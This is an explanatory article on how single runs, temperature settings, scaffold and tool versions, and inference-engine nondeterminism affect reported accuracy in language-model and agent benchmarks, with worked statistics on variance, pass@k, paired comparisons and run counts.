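# Single runs, temperature settings and tool versions in language-model benchmarks: how they distort reported accuracy and how to report them

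## What a benchmark score measures and where chance and settings enter

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each result right or wrong. The main score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to show that a method works, and companies use them to choose between products. Many benchmarks now consist of long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a real software project, in which the model works as an agent, which means it runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. The score is still a single percentage, even though the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and a change in its settings or software can move the score by several points.

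Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each try once to solve every issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects in which automated tests decide whether a repair works. A solves 155 issues (31%) and B solves 165 (33%). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses these percentages to illustrate a gain that could come from one favourable run, and describes one try per task as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards. An attempt is one try by an agent at one task. A run is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one attempt per task. An evaluation whose score comes from one run has a single-run design.

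B's lead would have to persist over repeated runs before we could call B the better agent. An agent has some probability of passing each task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the examples of 90% on one task and 50% on another. The average of these probabilities over all tasks is called pass@1. A single run only estimates pass@1, so B could lead by ten tasks because it was lucky on the uncertain ones.

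Anyone who calls one model "better" would also need to specify what it is better at. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. People read both into the same percentage. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy stays weak, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the set.

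Finally, A and B would have to differ only in the component credited with the higher score. If B contains a newer model and also ran with newer tools, the ten extra tasks may be due to the tools.

### How a model picks a token

Chance enters at the level of tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds its text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the mechanism step by step. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

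p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose a coding agent has written "Let me" and there are only three possible continuations, with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. At T = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, 13.52, gives the probabilities. At T = 0.2, dividing the logits by T gives 10, 7.5 and 2.5, whose exponentials are about 22,026, 1,808 and 12.

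| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 | Limit as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 2.0 | 54.7% | 92.4% | 100% |
| check | 1.5 | 33.1% | 7.6% | 0% |
| open | 0.5 | 12.2% | 0.05% | 0% |

The model's scores are the same in every column. The odds of "search" against "check" equal exp(0.5/T), so they are 1.6 to 1 at T = 1 and 12 to 1 at T = 0.2. Even at the lower temperature, chance has a large effect over a long text. An agent that faces ten choices as close as this one will pick the most likely token all ten times in only about 45% of attempts.

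T = 0 is a special case, since the formula would divide by zero. Software that accepts the value usually switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score and makes no random draw. Even then, the output repeats exactly only if the logits are the same each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies they have set up to test AI, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its servers.

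Temperature is one of several sampling settings, which govern how the decoder chooses the next token. Top_k restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens. Top_p restricts it to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced this method as nucleus sampling, so that the number of candidates could vary with the model's certainty. The seed is the starting value of the random-number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same draws as long as the probabilities and the rest of the computation stay the same. Reasoning effort, which is separate from the sampling settings, is a provider's control over how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Higher effort generally improves results but costs more.

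The effect of top_p depends on the temperature. In the example above, a top_p of 0.8 at T = 1 keeps "search" and "check" and rescales their probabilities to 62% and 38%. At T = 0.2, the probability of "search" alone exceeds 0.8, so the same top_p leaves it as the only candidate. If an evaluator reports top_p without the temperature, readers can't tell how random the choice was.

### From a single answer to an agent

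In a question-and-answer test, a different token often changes only the wording of the answer. Each token choice matters more for an agent, because the agent acts on the text it generates.

A scaffold is the program that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. The tools are functions such as a file editor, a search command or a web browser. They operate on an environment, which consists of the files, databases and installed software that the task involves. The harness is the software that sets up the tasks, starts the agent and scores the result. An agent SDK is a vendor's library that supplies a ready-made scaffold with built-in tools. Anthropic, for example, used its Agent SDK to build a long-running agent from the core components of Claude Code, its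 coding agent. Many authors write "harness" or "agent harness" when they mean the scaffold.

Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent's work as a loop. The scaffold assembles an input from the goal, the conversation so far, stored material and the list of tools. The model generates text, the scaffold parses that text into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next input. A changed token can therefore change an action, the resulting observation and the input to every later step. Some variation also comes from outside the decoder. A live database may have new contents or a tool may time out, and fixing the seed prevents neither.

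Bjarnason and colleagues, whose study of 60,000 recorded attempts supplies much of the evidence on repeated runs, traced how two attempts by the same agent diverged on one task, adding a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Both attempts ran at temperature 0 and produced identical text for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In its first tool call, the agent searched a single file in one attempt and the whole directory in the other. After the narrower search, it found the right file but inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed the task. After the wider search, it read the code more closely and repaired it correctly. This example shows how a seemingly harmless difference in phrasing can decide whether an agent completes a task, but one example cannot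 establish how often that happens.

A run's configuration consists of its model, sampling settings, reasoning effort, scaffold, tools and environment. All of these can affect the score, but a leaderboard entry usually names only the model and perhaps the scaffold.

### Variance and bias

A reported score can be inaccurate because of variance or bias. Variance is the spread of scores the evaluator would get by running the same configuration many times. Bias is the gap between the average of those scores and the quantity the evaluator claims to measure. The average squared error of a score equals its variance plus the square of its bias. Averaging over m independent runs divides the variance by m but does not change the bias.

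In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports an example of variance from her own evaluation tool. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. When she then ran both configurations three times, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had produced the advantage, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. The initial lead had come entirely from one unusually low score for the configuration that seemed weaker. Five tasks are too few to show how often this happens, but the example shows that a score reported to three decimal places may be unstable even in the first decimal place.

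Repeating runs does not remove bias. Suppose a company runs its agent at temperature 1, and an evaluator tests it at temperature 0 to get a steadier score. The evaluator is then measuring a different system. Averaging a hundred runs gives a precise estimate of accuracy at temperature 0, but if accuracy differs between the two temperatures, that estimate will be wrong for the agent the company runs. Jarmak objects for this reason to lowering the temperature as an easy way to reduce noise, though she accepts the lower setting where the deployed agent will also use it.

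Using the same settings for every model can still bias a comparison, depending on what the comparison is meant to show. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes two kinds of test. Testing whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model calls for constant prompts and settings, while testing what a model is capable of calls for conditions that bring out its best performance. A prompt that suits one model badly gives a biased estimate of that model's capability, even if every other model received the same prompt.

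A bias doesn't distort a comparison if it shifts both sides equally. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that show both equal and unequal shifts. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, switching from one scaffold to another lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 Medium's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. But the score of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, changed by nearly 48 points between the same two scaffolds, so its gap to the other two models depends on which scaffold the evaluator chose.

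### Three choices behind the number

Evaluators make three choices that contribute to these errors, often without comment: how many times to run the benchmark, what temperature to request, and which versions of the tools and agent SDK to install.

The score from a single run is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the agent's pass@1 under that configuration, so it may be well above or below the true value. Publishing only the best of several runs biases the reported score upward.

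Temperature can cause both errors. It changes how much the token choices vary, and it can also change the agent's average success rate, which biases the score when the tested temperature differs from the one the claim is about. Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature, because some current models no longer accept that setting.

Differences in tool and agent SDK versions mainly cause bias. An update may change the built-in tools, the instructions to the model or the rules for retrying a failed command. An evaluator who tests agent A in March and agent B in June, each with that month's release, compares two scaffolds as well as two models. If the evaluator attributes the whole difference in scores to the models, extra runs will not correct the mistake and will make it look better supported.

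On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of the benchmark in the opening example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold (the software around the model) and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to leaderboard data collected by Zhang and colleagues. The scores of six leading models, all tested with the standardised scaffold, spanned only 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. The leaderboard comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because other conditions may have differed between entries, and the conclusion does not extend to models of very unequal strength. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites work in which changing the model under one fixed scaffold multiplied the success rate by two or three. Both findings are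 consistent with treating a score as a result of the model and scaffold together.

How the work is divided between the model and the software around it also affects what a test can detect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares two kinds of setup. In one, the software performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates. In the other, the model does everything itself. Average scores were highest in the templated setups, where the models tied. Differences in reliability appeared when the models had to carry out the steps themselves. A tie between two models may therefore mean that they are equally able or that the software left them little to do.

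"Accuracy" therefore has no exact meaning unless the report names the configuration. Agent B's 33% is the share of 500 tasks that one model solved in one run, at some temperature and reasoning effort, with one version of a scaffold and its tools, in one environment. Even for the same model, changing any of these conditions may change the score.

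## Statistical theory: what one run per task can and cannot show

Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and solves task i with probability p_i on each attempt. Its score is the share of the N × m attempts that succeed, and its pass@1 is the average of the p_i. The score varies around pass@1, and if the attempts are independent, elementary probability gives the size of that variation.

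Each attempt counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Averaging m attempts divides the variance by m. Each task has a weight of 1/N in the score, and the weight enters the variance squared:

variance on a fixed task set = sum of p_i(1 − p_i) / (N² m)

With m = 1, the square root of this quantity is the run-to-run standard deviation, the spread of scores when the same configuration runs repeatedly on the same tasks.

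A hypothetical agent always solves 200 of 500 tasks, never solves 150, and solves each of the other 150 half the time. Its pass@1 is (200 + 75)/500, or 55%. Only the 150 uncertain tasks add variance, 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 in total, so the number of solved tasks has a standard deviation of about 6.1, or 1.2 percentage points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so in 95% of cases two runs of this unchanged agent will differ by at most about 3.4 points.

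### The same tasks or similar ones

That formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it gives the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. An estimate of generalized accuracy, which also covers similar tasks, is less certain because a different draw of 500 tasks might have been easier or harder.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe this with a hierarchical model. Nature first draws each p_i from a distribution of difficulties, and each attempt is then a coin toss that succeeds with probability p_i. Write V_within for the average of p_i(1 − p_i) and V_between for the variance of the p_i across tasks. The variance of the score is then

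variance for a wider population = V_between / N + V_within / (N m)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had earlier split the variance in the same way, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen "super-population". When each result is either right or wrong, V_within and V_between always sum to p(1 − p), where p is the average. In the example, they are 0.075 and 0.1725, which sum to 0.2475, or 0.55 × 0.45. With one attempt per task, the formula therefore reduces to the usual binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 2.2 points here.

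| Attempts per task | Standard error, same 500 tasks | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 points | 2.22 points |
| 5 | 0.55 points | 1.94 points |
| 10 | 0.39 points | 1.90 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.86 points |

Repeating the benchmark removes the uncertainty about accuracy on these 500 tasks but barely reduces the uncertainty about accuracy on other tasks. An evaluator who uses the binomial error for a claim about accuracy on the fixed set overstates the uncertainty. NIST shows this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the usual intervals are much wider than a valid interval for accuracy on those questions.

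Which column applies depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving theory test with published questions as a case where only the fixed list matters. For most benchmarks he considers the wider population the right target, because people care about the ability and not the specific questions. But an engineer checking whether a change to an agent altered its results on the company's own test suite has good reason to use the figure for the fixed list.

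An evaluator who turns either column into confidence intervals relies on the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals understate uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, an agent that solves 20 of 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero. Wang draws a milder conclusion from their results, that at 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails of the distribution.

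### What a single run hides

Suppose the example agent solves exactly 275 tasks in its only run. An agent that always solves those 275 tasks and never solves the others would produce this record, and its run-to-run standard deviation is zero. An agent with a 55% chance of solving each task could produce the same record, and its standard deviation is 2.2 points. One attempt per task can't distinguish these agents. If attempts are independent, the binomial error is the largest that the run-to-run standard deviation could be, and the true value may be anywhere below it.

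Two attempts at each task are enough to estimate V_within. The example agent's two attempts would disagree on about 75 of the 500 tasks, or 15%, and half of that share is V_within. With m attempts, the estimate for each task is the observed success rate times the observed failure rate, multiplied by m/(m − 1). Without that last factor, the estimate is biased low, and averaging over more tasks does not remove the bias.

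Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this limit in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They consider the average over a planned grid of runs, such as 880 coding tasks with five runs each. If all five results agree within every task, one run per task gives the exact average. But the evaluator cannot tell from those single runs that the results agree. By the paper's formula, a 95% interval that keeps its guarantee for all possible grids must therefore have an average width of at least about one percentage point for 880 tasks.

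Cheng and colleagues propose repeating only some tasks. With 1,100 attempts available, the evaluator runs all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to bound the error. If a fixed fraction of tasks is repeated and the repeats agree, the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, they obtained narrower intervals than uniform random sampling of the grid in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

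### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, condenses the split between tasks and attempts into one number. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a reliability measure for agents:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

The example agent has an ICC of 0.1725/0.2475, or 0.70, so 70% of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks and 30% from inconsistency on the same task. The run-to-run standard deviation equals the binomial error times √(1 − ICC), here 2.2 × 0.55 = 1.2 points. Even unlimited attempts at each task would remove only the share 1 − ICC, here 30%, of the variance in the wider-population error.

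A high ICC doesn't by itself mean a precise score, because the ICC also depends on the mix of tasks. If the evaluator drops the 350 tasks that the agent always or never solves, the ICC falls from 0.70 to zero. The agent is as consistent as before on the remaining tasks, and the number it solves still has a standard deviation of 6.1.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also uses the term ICC, but for the share of variance on one task that comes from differences between agent configurations. A high value there means that the configurations are easy to tell apart, whereas a high ICC across tasks does not indicate whether two agents differ.

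### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Pass@1 does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. For the example agent, both equal 55% at k = 1. At k = 5, pass@5 is 69% and pass^5 is 41%. As k grows, pass@k approaches 70%, the share of tasks the agent can solve at all, and pass^k approaches 40%, the share it always solves.

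If the agent solved task i in c_i of m attempts, the standard estimators, which Bjarnason and colleagues use, are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b exceeds a. The formulas go through every possible set of k attempts among the m and count the sets with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. Take a task with two successes in five attempts. Of the ten possible pairs, three contain only failures and one contains only successes, so the estimates for k = 2 are 0.7 and 0.1. Inserting the observed rate of 40% into 1 − (1 − p)² and p² would give 0.64 and 0.16 instead. That shortcut is biased, towards too low a pass@k and too high a pass^k.

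The estimators for pass@k and pass^k need at least k attempts per task, so a single run only gives estimates for k = 1. A pass@1 of 55% is compatible with a pass^2 from 30% to 55%, so someone who needs an agent to work every time learns very little from the pass@1 score.

### When the published run is a selected one

A single run gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1 only if the evaluator decides to report it before seeing the result. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so running the example agent five times and publishing the best score would raise its reported score by an average of 1.4 points.

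The bias from reporting the best of several runs grows slowly with the number of runs. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured it on ordinary machine-learning datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 10 random seeds inflated the AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 inflated it by 0.026, about 1.6 times as much. This agrees with theory, which puts the expected maximum at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The effect is smaller on larger test sets because scores vary less.

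This can happen even when nobody runs anything five times and every published score is an honest single run. Suppose a team keeps making changes that have no effect on the example agent, compares one run before with one run after each change, and publishes only the gains. Its average published gain will be about 1.4 points.

Leaderboards also select the highest score among many agents, which rewards luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) identifies this effect with the winner's curse known from auctions. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and each record was selected because it was the highest score observed. The same effect occurs within a single project when developers tune an agent and report the best variant's score on the same data they used to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 11 open-weight models and found a consistent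 upward bias.

Keeping the best of several attempts can still be sensible. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They used one set of flights to choose the best rule-abiding program from three attempts, then scored it on another set that the agents never saw. The median gain over a single attempt was 0.0081 AUC. This was a real improvement in the delivered program, because the flights used to choose it were not also used to score it. The bias arises when someone presents the result of such a procedure as what one attempt achieves.

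### How many runs a comparison needs

Let two agents run n times each on the same benchmark, with a run-to-run standard deviation of s for both. The difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these units. For a true gap d to pass that threshold in 80% of cases, it must lie a further 0.84 units above it. Setting d equal to 2.80 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

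n = 15.7 s² / d²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive this formula and apply it with the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their own data:

| True gain | Runs per agent, s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. In the opening example, agents A and B scored 31% and 33% after one run each. If B really is 2 points better and s is 1.5, A will still score higher in about 17% of single-run comparisons, and B's lead will be statistically significant in only about 15%. One run per agent becomes adequate when the gap is around 6 points.

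The formula assumes that s is known. The entries of 1 in the table depend on an estimate of s from earlier runs, because a single pair of runs cannot provide one. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normal. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 groups of ten runs for normality, and 11 passed, though a test on ten runs can detect only large departures.

Comparing agents on a single task takes many more runs, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to establish the differences between agents on their flight-delay problem. With three runs each, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

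### Comparing task by task

Two agents that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard. Subtracting their results task by task cancels this shared difficulty, which is why Miller recommends a paired analysis over a comparison of the two totals. For the wider population, the variance of the difference is

variance of the difference = (V_diff + V_within,A / m + V_within,B / m) / N

where V_diff is the variance across tasks of the gap between the agents' success probabilities. If both agents find the same tasks hard, V_diff is much smaller than the sum of their separate V_between terms.

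Suppose an update raises the example agent's chance on its 150 uncertain tasks from 50% to 60% and changes nothing else. Its pass@1 rises by 3 points to 58%. The standard error of the measured gain depends heavily on the analysis:

| Analysis | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Paired | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |

The 3-point gain is clear only when pairing and repetition are combined. Pairing removes the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, and repetition removes the luck of individual attempts. Without pairing, the luck of task selection is so large that running each task ten times as often barely helps. This example favours pairing, because the two versions agree on 350 tasks. Wang reports a similar pattern for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the smallest significant difference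 falls from 12 points to 8 with either method alone and to between 2 and 4 with both.

This can change a conclusion, as it did when he compared two models on SWE-bench Verified during their training. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing raised the gap to 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, raised it to 3.5.

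When only single runs exist, a reader with the task-level results can use a simple version of the paired test. The reader counts the tasks that only agent A solved and those that only agent B solved, then divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Agents A and B solved 155 and 165 tasks, a difference of ten. If they disagreed on 80 tasks, the result is 10/√80, or 1.1, which is below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. If they disagreed on only 20, it is 2.2, which is above it. Whether the same two scores differ significantly therefore depends on how many tasks the agents disagreed on.

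Miller also derives the number of tasks needed to detect a difference d with 80% power:

N = 7.85 × (V_diff + V_within,A / m + V_within,B / m) / d²

If V_diff is 1/9 and answers are perfectly repeatable, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. On a benchmark of 198 questions where V_within is 1/6 for each model, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Setting V_diff to zero gives the formula for runs on a fixed task set.

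A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. With enough attempts, any consistent gap becomes significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 61% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 60% chance. A majority vote over many answers would bring both to 100%.

### Tasks and attempts that belong together

The formulas for a wider population treat tasks as independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one text. An agent that misunderstands the text may miss them all. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding the products of the deviations within each group:

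SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/N²) × sum over groups, and over pairs i ≠ j within a group, of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the result on item i and s̄ is the overall average. The extra term is close to zero if the results within a group are unrelated, but if they always agree, each group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary 0.44. Issues from the same software project could form similar clusters in a coding benchmark.

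Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. An evaluator who runs the example agent ten times and treats the outcome as 5,000 independent results will calculate a standard error of 0.70 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that this approach understates the true error for the wider population, which is 1.90 points in this example. The same figure is too large for the fixed task set, where the correct standard error is 0.39 points.

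### When results vary more than the formulas allow

Overdispersion is variation in excess of what the binomial distribution predicts. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, model it in two stages. They start from the Rasch model, long used in educational testing, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

If that were the whole story, the number of successes in m attempts would follow a binomial distribution with probability p. Their extension lets the probability itself vary around p according to a beta distribution, whose concentration κ controls how tightly it clusters. In the usual form of this beta-binomial model, the number of successes has the variance

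m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) / (κ + 1)]

Two attempts that share the same draw have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1). When κ is very large, the model reduces to the binomial. With p = 0.5 and κ = 4, the number of successes in ten attempts has a standard deviation of 2.6 instead of the binomial's 1.6, and the ten attempts provide about as much information about p as three or four independent ones.

Buran and Čadek found that the extension fitted the data much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, found that beta-binomial models predicted held-out results far better than binomial ones. The UK AI Security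 Institute (AISI) also found a better fit on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

A better fit does not identify its cause, and whether the earlier formulas still hold depends on that cause. If an agent is simply better at a particular task than its overall ability suggests, the fixed-set formula still holds, because it gives each agent its own p_i on every task. The formula fails if something affects a whole run, such as a slow server that makes many tasks time out together. A shared disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise the example agent's run-to-run standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.6 points, and extra attempts made during the same disturbance would not average it out.

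Data in *Beyond the Singular* suggest that such disturbances occur. Zhang, Cai and Chen generated 50 answers per question from four open models and compared the best and worst single runs. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, average accuracy was 85.6% and the gap was 18.6 points. If the attempts were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 1 point, and the best and worst of 50 runs would differ by only about 4 points. A fault affecting some entire runs is a more plausible explanation. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the same problems, the gap was 2.3 points, which independent attempts could produce.

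### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator could spend the money for repeated runs on new tasks instead. By the formula, new tasks are the better choice when a single score is meant to describe a wider population of tasks. With the total number of attempts fixed, V_within/(N m) stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while V_between/N falls with every added task. For the example agent, 5,000 attempts give a standard error of 1.9 points as ten runs of 500 tasks and 0.7 points as one run of 5,000 tasks.

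This advantage nearly vanishes in a paired comparison of similar agents. For the update that raised pass@1 from 55% to 58%, ten attempts at 500 tasks give a standard error of 0.58 points, and one attempt at 5,000 tasks gives 0.55. Pairing cancels out the difficulty the agents share, so the remaining noise comes mostly from individual attempts, and both designs average over 5,000 of them. Wang's measurements across many benchmarks indicate that attempt noise is usually larger than task noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was about twice as large. Task noise can be larger at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from tasks at temperature 0.2 and from attempts at 0.8, with about the same total.

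Because that total does not change, lowering the temperature is also a poor substitute for repeating runs. If temperature 0 made the example agent's 150 uncertain tasks repeatable, with half always solved and half never solved, its run-to-run standard deviation would drop to zero. But the standard error of its estimated accuracy on the wider population of tasks would stay at 2.2 points, and repeating runs could not reduce it. Miller warns against using a lower temperature this way, partly for this reason.

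New tasks are often unavailable. An evaluator who has used every task in SWE-bench Verified can only repeat tasks or change the benchmark by writing new ones. Cutting tasks to make room for repeats may leave too few to preserve the full benchmark's conclusions. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results to find the smallest share of tasks that would preserve them. The share was 15% for AppWorld but 90% for SWE-bench Verified. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons unresolved when any difference counted, however small.

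Adding tasks or repeat runs does not reduce every source of error. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the variation due to models, tasks and scaffolds in 22 agent benchmarks. Some models do better with some scaffolds, and the error this causes shrinks only as more scaffolds are tested. They estimate that where the main limit is the small number of scaffolds tested, even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

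## Experiments on inference engines: why temperature zero does not make output repeatable

On a question-and-answer benchmark, the same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, because the logits change slightly between attempts. If they did not change, each question would have a success probability of either 0 or 1, and one run would measure benchmark accuracy exactly. The logit changes arise in the inference engine, the software that runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs) and handles incoming requests. Most of the experiments below use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source engines.

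### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

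A model computes its logits through a long chain of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU's cores. When the engine processes many requests together, each core can compute complete sums on its own. With only a few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. Both methods add the same numbers, but in a different order.

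The choice between them depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together. On a shared server, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at the same moment. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

Small numerical differences usually don't change which token is chosen, except when the top two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's percentages correspond to a logit gap of 0.125. The model was running in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have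 erased the lead.

Once one token differs, all the later text can differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects were significant for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1. A long answer is more likely than a short one to contain a point where the top two tokens are almost equally probable.

### Why concurrency alone does not explain it

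Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a language model needs to generate text typically do not add results in the order that GPU cores finish. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result each time, down to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that output varies because GPU cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Some kernels do add results as they arrive, so their totals can change from run to run.

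Multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix did give different values depending on whether the row was alone or in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the difference was the same every time the script ran. The engine is therefore repeatable if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user who controls only one of those requests still sees varying output. The engine lacks batch invariance, the property that a request gives the same numbers whatever other requests the server processes with it.

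Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the concurrency explanation by quoting an unnamed preprint, and the quoted sentence appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware deliberately, so their measurements don't depend on that explanation.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports agent tests that fit the explanation based on batches and request order. Three models worked on pairs of tasks with identical prompts at temperature 0. Within a run, the two attempts in a pair used the same number of steps and tokens in only 31 to 46 of 60 pairs, depending on the model. Yet when the experimenters reran one set of 80 attempts, all 80 came out exactly as before. The tests did not identify the cause, but chance alone would be unlikely to reproduce all 80 attempts.

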